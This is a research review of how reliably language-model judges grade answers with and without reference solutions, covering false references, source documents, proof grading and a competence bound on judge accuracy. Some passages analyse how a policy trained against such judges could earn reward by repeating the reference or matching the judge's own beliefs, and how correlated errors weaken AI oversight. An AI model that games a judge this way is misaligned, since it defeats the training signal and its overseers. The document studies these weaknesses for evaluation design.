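A false solution made every judge much less accurate than no solution. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the judges withheld roughly 4% to 12% of the marks when they had no solution or the true one, and about 29% to 60% when they had a false one. So they deferred to false solutions even on answers they could usually recognise as right. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a fully correct answer.

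This result largely agrees with what Lee and colleagues found where the two studies overlap, although it looks like the reverse. In both, most judges often penalised right answers that contradicted a wrong reference. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o departed strikingly from its instructions when it rejected wrong answers that *matched* a wrong reference. Yeadon and colleagues did not test that pairing separately, and few of GPT-3.5's answers probably contained the mechanical changes they made. Both sets of results would fit a judge that passes an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge.

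The rank correlations fell less sharply than accuracy, and Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges can still rank good answers above bad ones. This is only limited reassurance for training, because each question had only one answer, so the correlations compare answers to different questions. GRPO compares answers to the same question and provides no training signal if they all get zero. If one wrong answer matches the false reference, the judge may rank it above the right ones.

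### What decides whether the reference wins

Judges seem to override a reference more often when it contradicts a fact they have learned well. Lee and colleagues found larger losses on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned well. Losses were also larger when the planted name was famous. For example, a judge has more reason to reject Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man* than to reject a little-known actor.

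In another test, the researchers took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the new reference. Accuracy was almost the same as with the original reference. They infer that judges can follow a reference when it agrees with their knowledge. But the original reference contradicted the judge's answer on these questions, and accuracy did not visibly suffer there either. The judge was probably unsure of its answers. If so, judges override references mainly on subjects they know well, where they are most likely to be right to do so.

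Details that no judge could know in advance are at the other extreme. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent enters when it uses a tool, such as a vehicle ID in a car booking. The researchers gave four judges a reference with the right value, then replaced only that value with a wrong one. On two of the three test sets, the wrong values were mistakes by real models. On those two sets, the judges' acceptance of right values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58.

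Judges are also more likely to accept the value in a reference when it is plausible. In the third test set, a rule had generated the wrong values, and the judges accepted few of them before the swap. Putting such a value in the reference raised its acceptance by at most 20 points, but acceptance of the right value fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges. An implausible reference can therefore cause false rejects without causing many false accepts.

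Reasoning has mixed effects. On SciQ with random swaps, the standard Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points and its thinking version only 14. Yeadon and colleagues found that a DeepSeek reasoning model made slightly larger errors with false solutions than DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.391 against 0.369), but that asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its error to 0.253. Perhaps training a model to reason makes it follow the reference more closely, while asking an ordinary model to reason brings out its own knowledge, but these are too few models to establish that.

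Judges given the same task also differ in how much they defer to the reference. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges looked for citations of outdated clauses in documents. One judge caught 41% of the planted errors when it had no record of which clauses were in force, and 7% when a false record listed the outdated clause as current. Another caught 32% without a record and 31% with the false one. The comparison covers only nine clauses, too few to measure how much judges vary.

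The two studies don't establish that judges reject a wrong reference when it contradicts a familiar fact but follow it on long derivations. Most of the physics questions were worth only one or two marks, and the studies used different judges, prompts and kinds of falsehood. A proper test would give the same judges equally plausible wrong references for short and long problems.

### Does permission to disagree free the judge?

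The prompt used by Yeadon and colleagues told the judge to credit an alternative method that was clearly correct, but also to be strict and to mark by comparison with the solution. When the judges had the true solution, 12 answers that had earned full marks from the human markers got zero from all five judges. Without a solution, this happened 9 times. The difference is small, but permission to credit other methods did not prevent false rejects.

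An instruction to ignore a text may not work either. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge, with a passage in the prompt as a distraction. It gave the answer it had originally favoured 89% of the time when the passage agreed, 72% when an implausible passage disagreed, and 34% when a plausible passage disagreed. Changing the strength of the instruction altered the scores but not this pattern. A tolerant judge faces a similar difficulty when it must assess an answer on its merits with a plausible reference in view, though the experiment tested question answering rather than grading.

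Judges can also fail to use an option their instructions allow. The instructions in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) allowed a mixed verdict on claims with evidence on both sides, yet judges often gave a one-sided verdict. On most of these claims, they had listed the opposing evidence just before ruling against it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion and left the answer unchanged, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge reversed it in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's.

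Judges respond more reliably to instructions about how strict to be. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that replacing a strict safety rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as intended. But a lenient rubric lowers the threshold for acceptance, whereas in tolerant grading the judge must recognise which departures from the reference are good.

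A judge told to be lenient may accept wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), the "lenient" persona included instructions to give partial credit and not to penalise minor errors. With this persona, Llama-3.1-8B began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and its accuracy fell by about 10 points. Personas hardly affected the best judges. Explaining more in the prompt could also backfire when the aim is leniency, because *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that detailed prompts generally made judges stricter.

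Average scores are a poor way to tell whether a new instruction has worked. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) told a judge to prioritize accuracy. The overall score barely moved, but the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than when the same set-up was run twice.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a tolerant instruction fully removes the reference's influence on a judge. They don't show how much it reduces that influence, because none of them gave the same judges the same wrong references under both a strict and a tolerant instruction.

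### What the judge's actual rule rewards

A policy learns from the rule that the judge applies, whatever the prompt says. Suppose each question has one right answer, the reference gives it 90% of the time, and the judge's own belief is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The judge can only check whether an answer matches the reference or its own belief. The table shows how often three policies would then earn the reward:

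| The judge passes an answer that matches | Policy that is always right | Policy that repeats the reference | Policy that repeats the judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference | 90% | 100% | 72% |
| Both the reference and its belief | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Either the reference or its belief | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Its belief | 80% | 72% | 100% |

A strict instruction is meant to produce the result in the first row. A judge that behaves like GPT-4o on the swapped references is closer to the second row, so its own competence already limits the reward under strict grading. Such a judge no longer favours the expert's mistakes, but it doesn't reward correcting them either, so no answer can pass on 28% of the questions.

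Tolerance might move a judge towards the third row, where a right answer usually passes even if the expert was wrong. But the expert's mistakes still pass, and now the judge's mistakes do too. If the judge ignores the reference, its grades can be no more accurate than its own beliefs. A judge that can follow a sound argument to an answer it would not have given could do better than this table shows, though.

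To find out which rule a judge applies, a developer needs to give it wrong references and test it on both correct answers and wrong answers that repeat the reference's mistake. A judge that follows the reference will reject the correct answers, but so will one that requires answers to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. The wrong answers distinguish the two, because only the judge that follows the reference will accept them.

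## How well do judges grade without a reference, and can other evidence replace it?

A developer who doesn't want a judge to defer to a reference can withhold it, and can supply other evidence instead. Several groups have measured the effect by having the same judges grade the same answers with and without a reference, with no training involved.

### Questions with one right answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) put 200 questions to six language models and collected 1,200 answers. They used 160 new questions on business and finance, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Three analysts marked each answer and counted it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

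Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. It had either no reference, one it had written itself, or one written by a human expert. The researchers measured agreement with the analysts using Cohen's κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of verdicts that agree and c is the share that would agree by chance. Here c is about 0.5, so a κ of 0 is no better than guessing, and a κ of 0.3 means the judge picked the right answer about 65% of the time. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had answered wrongly.

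| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
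| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When judging without a reference, GPT-4o picked the right answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer itself and about 65% of the time on the others. Phi-4 did no better than guessing on questions it had answered wrong. Every judge did better on questions it could answer when it first wrote its own reference, but none did better on the rest, presumably because the reference was then usually wrong. If a judge can answer most of the questions in a test, its overall agreement figure hides this weakness.

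Krumdick and colleagues also report that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with poor ones. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. In the test above, Qwen's advantage came from the questions GPT-4o could not answer, where Qwen with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.16. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, it scored 0.86 and Qwen scored 0.78.

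The analysts could see the human references while marking, which favours judges that saw the same text. But references by GPT-4o worked almost as well once people had confirmed that they were correct, so correctness seems to matter more than who wrote the reference. People still need to check the references, because 15 of the 40 by GPT-4 that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.

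A larger test, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), gives similar results. It uses 1,000 questions with short answers, each with one right and one wrong response, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. It excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
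| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |

Without the reference, Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors. Qwen3-4B with a reference was far more accurate than Qwen3-235B without one, though the larger model has almost sixty times as many parameters. Reward models, which developers train to score answers without a reference, did no better. The best of them gave the right response the higher score 78% of the time. One that scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, scored only 63% here.

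These experiments measure what it costs to remove a reference that is nearly always correct. *VerifyBench* even defines a right response as one that agrees with the reference, so a response that corrects a faulty reference counts as wrong. To see when removal would pay, take the two accuracies of Qwen3-32B and suppose that it always obeys a wrong reference. It then rejects the right response, and it also rejects the wrong one unless that happens to repeat the reference's mistake, so it is correct half the time. If e is the share of references that are wrong, the judge is more accurate without them when

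0.958(1 − e) + 0.5e < 0.789,

which requires e to be above about 37%. If the wrong response always repeated the reference's mistake, the threshold would be about 18%.

GPT-4's references for the MT-Bench questions contained enough errors to reach the higher threshold. The references for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, with 16 wrong out of 99, come close to the lower one. Both thresholds are probably too low, because questions the expert gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. However, the calculation treats all errors alike, although systematic errors do more harm in training.

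### Generous judges and suspicious ones

Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* that judges tended to credit wrong answers when they graded without a reference. They tested judges in three languages, first on their knowledge of the task and then on grading with and without a reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. A reversal isn't necessarily an improvement, since judges follow wrong references too, but on a subset that people had also marked, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge on a sample with references before trusting it without them.

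Marks on a scale have a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 judges rated single responses to 5,000 prompts, the ratings crowded near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. It attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation.

High marks alone would do little harm under GRPO, but marks that are bunched together and vary between runs are worse. Suppose seven of eight answers get a 9 and one gets an 8. The standard deviation is only 0.33, so the answer with the 8 has an advantage of −2.6 and the others have +0.4. If the judge gave that 8 by chance, training pushes the policy strongly away from an answer that was as good as the rest.

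Judges without a reference can also be too strict. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to find errors in news summaries without showing it the articles, and it objected to 80% of the correct sentences. That rate is partly due to their procedure, which counted an objection if the judge raised it in any of three runs. Still, the contrast with lenient grading suggests that a judge without evidence has trouble telling correct statements from incorrect ones, and that the task and the prompt determine whether it accepts or rejects too much.

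### The source in place of the reference

A judge cannot detect some errors without the right document. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. This reads like a careful answer, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

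A reference is one acceptable output, while a source document is the material that every acceptable output must agree with. Kumar and colleagues tested both kinds of evidence on two tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The first task used 632 sentences from summaries of news articles, and about half of the sentences had errors. The reference was a human-written summary, and the source was the article. The second task used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to short factual questions, with the correct answer as the reference and a passage of background knowledge as the source.

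They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong items that the judge rejects and the share of right items that it accepts. Guessing gives 0.5. J, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong answers, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

| What the judge saw besides the output | Summaries: correct sentences rejected | Summaries: balanced accuracy | J | Factual questions: balanced accuracy | J |
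|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 80% | 0.565 | 0.13 | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| Reference | 85% | 0.552 | 0.10 | 0.919 | 0.84 |
| Source | 31% | 0.769 | 0.54 | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| Both | 70% | 0.618 | 0.24 | about 0.90 | 0.81 |

On the summaries, a correct reference was no better than no reference, because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. Suppose an article on a flood reports how many people left their homes and which bridge closed, and the reference mentions only the people. A summary that mentions the bridge is accurate, but nothing in the reference supports it, so the judge marks it as an error. With the article, the judge could have checked that the bridge closed. A right answer to a factual question, by contrast, has to match the reference. In the earlier arithmetic, this means that many sentences that differ from a reference summary are right,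 but almost no answers that differ from a correct short answer are.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reference's success on the factual questions is automatic, because a right answer repeats the reference. With the reference, the judge rejected only 4% of right answers. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the background passage. The wrong answers in this set also seem to be partly recognisable on their own. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher when it saw only the answer than when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to form its own belief about the answer and grade against that. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so this explanation is a guess.

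When the judge was given the reference as well as the article, the share of correct summary sentences it objected to rose from 31% to 70%, close to the rate with the reference alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge makes the easier comparison, because matching two short summaries takes less work than searching an article for the relevant passage. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one judge and one set of summaries, though two further runs gave similar results. The result is a problem for tolerant grading, because adding the reference led the judge to reject good departures from it even though the article contained the evidence needed to recognise them.

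A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges whose prices differ by a factor of 10 or more had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, can't determine what a particular document contains without being given it. The comparison is weaker evidence about questions of general knowledge or reasoning, because a better model may have learned more of what those questions require.

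The judge grades nearly as well with a small part of the source, provided it is the right part. On answers to questions about retrieved passages, it found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. With the full source, it found 93% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Mixing the source with up to ten irrelevant documents lowered performance by 2 to 5 points. Giving the judge a source that belonged to a different question was much worse, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each objection reduced false alarms by about a seventh, with almost no drop in errors found.

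Source documents let a judge reward answers that are better than an expert's reference. A policy that reads an article more carefully than the person who wrote the reference summary can earn credit for it. But the judge is then limited by the source, and may object to a true statement that the source omits or accept a false one that it contains. When a question comes without a document, a developer can retrieve one, as Feng and colleagues did with their notes from Wikipedia. For a research plan or a mathematical proof, there may be no document to retrieve.

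### Written proofs

The experiments show that a reference can be useful for grading proofs, even though a theorem can have many valid proofs, just as an article can have many good summaries.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts mark 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems, using the 0–7 scale of the mathematical olympiads. Six judges then marked the proofs in four conditions: with only the problem and the proof, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps, and with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions. The experts used the same schemes but were told to credit valid methods that the schemes did not cover.

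The average error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark. The ranking column gives Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the judge's ranking of proofs of the same problem matches the experts' ranking. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | Average error: neither / reference / scheme / both | Ranking: neither / reference / scheme / both |
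|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 / 1.33 / 1.07 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 / 1.40 / 1.02 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.54 / 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 / 1.91 / 1.14 / 1.34 | 0.32 / 0.41 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 / 1.50 / 1.23 / 1.37 | 0.43 / 0.47 / 0.51 / 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 / 2.74 / 1.30 / 1.36 | 0.10 / 0.29 / 0.45 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 / 2.37 / 1.83 / 2.20 | 0.21 / 0.34 / 0.38 / 0.48 |

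Every judge was least accurate with neither aid, and was then too generous by an average of between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Without the aids, o3 gave weak proofs about 1.7 points more than it did with both, and strong proofs about 0.8 points less, so its marks for good and bad proofs were closer together. Ma and colleagues think that a judge without a solution struggles to tell how far a failed attempt got. This may be why a reference helps with proofs and not with summaries. A solution shows the judge where the difficulty of the problem lies, which is useful even when a proof takes another route.

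For training with GRPO, a judge's ranking ability matters more than its error. The strongest judges kept most of their ranking ability without any aid; o3's, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.44. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.43 to 0.10, so a policy would have had very little to learn from its marks.

The marking scheme improved grading more than the reference solution did, and for five of the six judges the scheme alone gave a smaller average error than the two together. The differences are mostly within the margins of error. All six judges gave higher marks on average when the solution was added to the scheme, whereas a reference lowered the marks for news summaries. Some of the scheme's advantage arises because the experts used it too. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated scheme for the same problems, o3 agreed with the experts less.

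A reference may also narrow the accuracy gap between cheap and expensive judges. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave five judges a reference solution and had them pass or fail 200 olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7, which cost a hundred times as much, agreed on 85.5%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, so the two are about equal. A judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%. Grayzel contrasts this with a study by Naik and colleagues, in which cheap judges without references trailed the best models by about 10%. He infers that a reference reduces the work the judge has to do itself. The two studies used different proofs and judges, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

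Even with references, judges do not match experts. Grayzel's strictest rule passes a proof only if three cheap judges all pass it, yet human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. The proofs come from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). That paper's automatic grader has both a reference solution and guidelines, but the paper still relies on human marks for its main results. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found none that agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

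### Proofs that take another route

These overall figures don't separate out the case that matters most for the expert ceiling, which is a correct proof by a method that the reference doesn't use. Human markers give such proofs full credit. The markers for *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, were told to grade the soundness of the argument, not its similarity to the reference. But the test sets give a judge few chances to wrongly mark down such a proof. In Ma and colleagues' set, even the best model earned 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so most proofs were flawed whatever their method. Ospanov and colleagues made their human-written test proofs by planting errors in reference solutions, so those proofs mostly use the reference's method. Both designs favour judges that have the reference.

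Developers try to protect unusual proofs through the judge's instructions. One grading prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write proofs, puts mathematical validity first and lists the reference last, as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity". *RefGrader* (2025) instead gives the judge several reference solutions. The judge groups them by approach, picks the group closest to the proof, and grades against that. Using a similar reference improved most measures of grading even without a rubric. This doesn't help when a proof uses a new method, because somebody must already have found a similar solution.

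Ma and colleagues also compared strict and tolerant instructions for three judges that had the reference and the marking scheme. The tolerant prompt allowed equal credit for valid alternatives, while the strict one required the judges to penalise any departure from the scheme.

| Judge | Average error: tolerant / strict | Average over-marking: tolerant / strict | Ranking: tolerant / strict |
|---|---|---|---|
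| o3 | 0.96 / 1.10 | −0.01 / −0.30 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 / 1.23 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 / 1.27 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a tolerant prompt suits the strongest judge and that weaker judges need strict instructions. That is sound advice for anyone who needs accurate marks. Strictness lowered every judge's marks by about a third of a point, which brought the two generous judges closer to the experts. For training, however, the ranking column favors the tolerant prompt, under which all three judges ordered the proofs of a given problem better. The differences are small, and with only three proofs per problem they could be partly luck.

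## Can a judge grade an answer to a question it cannot solve?

In the experiments by Krumdick and colleagues, judges without a reference graded much better on questions they could answer themselves. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a judge with no reference can compare an answer only with the one it would give itself, so it has to solve the question to grade it. The paper derives from this a limit on how well a judge of a given competence can grade.

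### A judge that solves the question in private

Their model rests on three assumptions. The judge forms a private answer, which is right with probability c (its competence) and doesn't depend on the answer it is grading. If the private answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers. The judge accepts the policy's answer if it matches the private one and otherwise rejects it.

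A right answer therefore passes with probability c. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The difference between these acceptance rates is J, which in Rad and colleagues' theory decides whether training makes a policy better or worse:

J = c − (1 − c)/(k − 1) = (ck − 1)/(k − 1).

Chen and colleagues state their result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect grading gives 1. For yes-or-no verdicts the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so

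AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

For example, a judge that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6 and the AUC is 0.8.

The judge does better than chance only if c, its own accuracy on the questions, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of answer options. With five options, a judge that guesses is right 20% of the time, and it accepts 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC towards 0.5 but not past it.

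Free-text questions have so many possible wrong answers that two independent mistakes almost never coincide. The chance of accepting a wrong answer therefore approaches zero, and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2. Under the model, a judge that can answer only 30% of free-text questions has a J of 0.3, and all its errors are false rejects. This is hard to reconcile with the many judges that accept wrong free-text answers too readily.

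The limit is the same as for any judge that follows only its own belief. A policy that is always right receives an average reward of c, while one that predicts the judge's private answer receives 1.

### Shared mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, which violates the first two assumptions. Let ρ be the probability that the judge's private answer matches a wrong answer from the policy. The AUC is then (1 + c − ρ)/2, and the judge does better than chance only if c exceeds ρ.

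Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

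Suppose a question has four options, and the judge and the policy choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If the judge is as likely to be right on questions the policy gets wrong as on the others, ρ is 0.6(1 − c), and the threshold for c rises from 25% to 37.5%. A judge with a competence of 60% then has an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 if errors were independent. The real loss is probably larger, because the judge also tends to get questions wrong when the policy does.

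Free text offers only partial protection, because independent mistakes rarely coincide but popular misconceptions do. A judge that would itself answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia will accept that answer from any policy that makes the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers at a time as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, since it gave no credit for right answers to questions it had got wrong. The experiment made judges grade by matching answers to their own, so it shows what follows from the model's third assumption but doesn't test whether ordinary judges behave that way.

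Better judges may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges favour models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. Adding judges also helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two, with a stronger correlation among the accurate frontier judges.

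### Easy questions flatter the judge

A judge can reach a high AUC without reading the answers. Suppose a policy gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Its AUC is 0.9, though it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on any question.

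Chen and colleagues work out the size of this distortion. Let p be the policy's accuracy on a question and p̄ its average over all questions. Pooling answers to different questions changes the AUC by

½ Cov(p, c) × [1/p̄ − 1/((k − 1)(1 − p̄))],

where Cov(p, c) is the covariance between the policy's accuracy and the judge's competence. It is positive when the same questions are hard for both. In free text the second term in the brackets vanishes, so pooling then always inflates the result. The remedy is to compare right and wrong answers only within the same question. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison, so the within-question AUC is also the relevant figure for training.

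### Testing the limit

Chen and colleagues tested their formula on a system that improves an AI agent by revising its written instructions rather than the model's parameters. The system kept a revision only if it raised the agent's score against an answer key. A judge also scored the same answers, but its scores did not affect which revisions the system kept. The agent ran on Claude Haiku, and the judges were Claude Sonnet and Haiku itself. The researchers measured each judge's competence by having it answer the questions itself.

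| Questions | Judge | k | Competence | Limit on AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Sonnet | 5 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 (within question) |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | very large | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 (within question) |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | very large | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 (within question) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Sonnet | 4 | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
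| GPQA-Diamond | Haiku | 4 | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

For mathematics, the limit is 0.5 + (5 × 0.267 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.542, and Sonnet's grading was no better than guessing. For the factual questions, the limit is (1 + 0.567)/2 = 0.783. Sonnet came close to it, and pooling the answers would have given Sonnet 0.855, above the limit. Haiku fell furthest short of its limit on the factual questions, perhaps because it was grading its own answers and had all the misconceptions behind them.

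Haiku exceeded the limit on GPQA-Diamond. The agent answered each question only once, so right and wrong answers to the same question could not be compared, and differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated Haiku's result. Haiku may also be more competent when grading than when answering alone, because the agent's reasoning helps it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a grading competence of 0.66 would explain the result, but by their formula it would take about 0.69.

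The prediction that grading falls to chance when competence is near 1/k is a more telling test than the upper limit, which a judge that guessed at random would stay below. Results from four more judges, made by other developers, support this prediction. On mathematics, their competence ranged from 8% to 21% and their AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. On the factual questions, their competence ranged from 33% to 80% and their AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, had a competence of 73% and an AUC of 0.76 on GPQA-Diamond, but 8% and 0.31 on mathematics.

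These AUCs are all pooled. The formula caps the two weakest judges on the factual questions at about 0.67, but they reached 0.75 and 0.77. Pooling inflated AUCs on these questions by 0.12 to 0.19 in the main tests, which is enough to explain the excess. Passing the 25% threshold doesn't make a judge useful, since on GPQA-Diamond a judge with a competence of 42% had an AUC of 0.47.

### Why benchmark scores overstate competence

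A developer who wants to apply the formula needs to know the judge's competence, and published benchmark scores usually overstate it. Sonnet scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished within the length limit, but 62.6% when they counted unfinished answers as failures. Reasoning models tend to reach the limit on questions they can't solve, so leaving those questions out raises the score.

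Some of the remaining score may come from memory, because GPQA-Diamond has been public for years. Sonnet scored 54.7% on newer questions of similar subject and difficulty, although the two sets may not be equally hard. A score of 84% implies a limit of 0.89 on the AUC, while 54.7% implies a limit of 0.70.

### Putting the judge in control

In a small trial, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which revisions of the agent's instructions to keep. A judge passed their screening if its within-question AUC was reliably above 0.5. They ran the factual task three times and the mathematics task twice.

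| Questions | What decides | Harmful revisions accepted | Useful revisions rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual | Judge that passed (AUC 0.735) | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| Factual | Judge that failed (AUC 0.620) | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual | Chance | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed (AUC 0.425) | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
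| Mathematics | Chance | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

The judge that passed the screening never accepted a harmful revision, while both judges that failed it did. On mathematics, the judge did worse than chance. But the screening didn't predict the final scores on the factual questions, where the judge that passed ended slightly below the one that failed, and both ended below chance. With so few runs, the trial suggests at most that screening can predict the kind of mistake a judge will make.

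### Do judges really solve the question first?

The model's central assumption is only partly true of real judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade each other's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions without a reference. The judges tended to write their own solution and compare it with the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution, as the model predicts, but most had some other cause.

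The model fits false accepts less well. In it, the false accept rate depends on the judge and the number of options but not on the policy's capability, which Zhou and colleagues found mattered greatly. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Its false accept rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, which limits J to at most 0.17 even if the judge accepted every right answer.

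They attribute this to how weaker models fail. A weak model's wrong solutions often contain visible slips such as self-contradictions, while a strong model carries one early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. So judges can catch some errors without being able to solve the problem, but they lose this advantage as the policy improves. However, the study compares different models and doesn't follow one policy through training.

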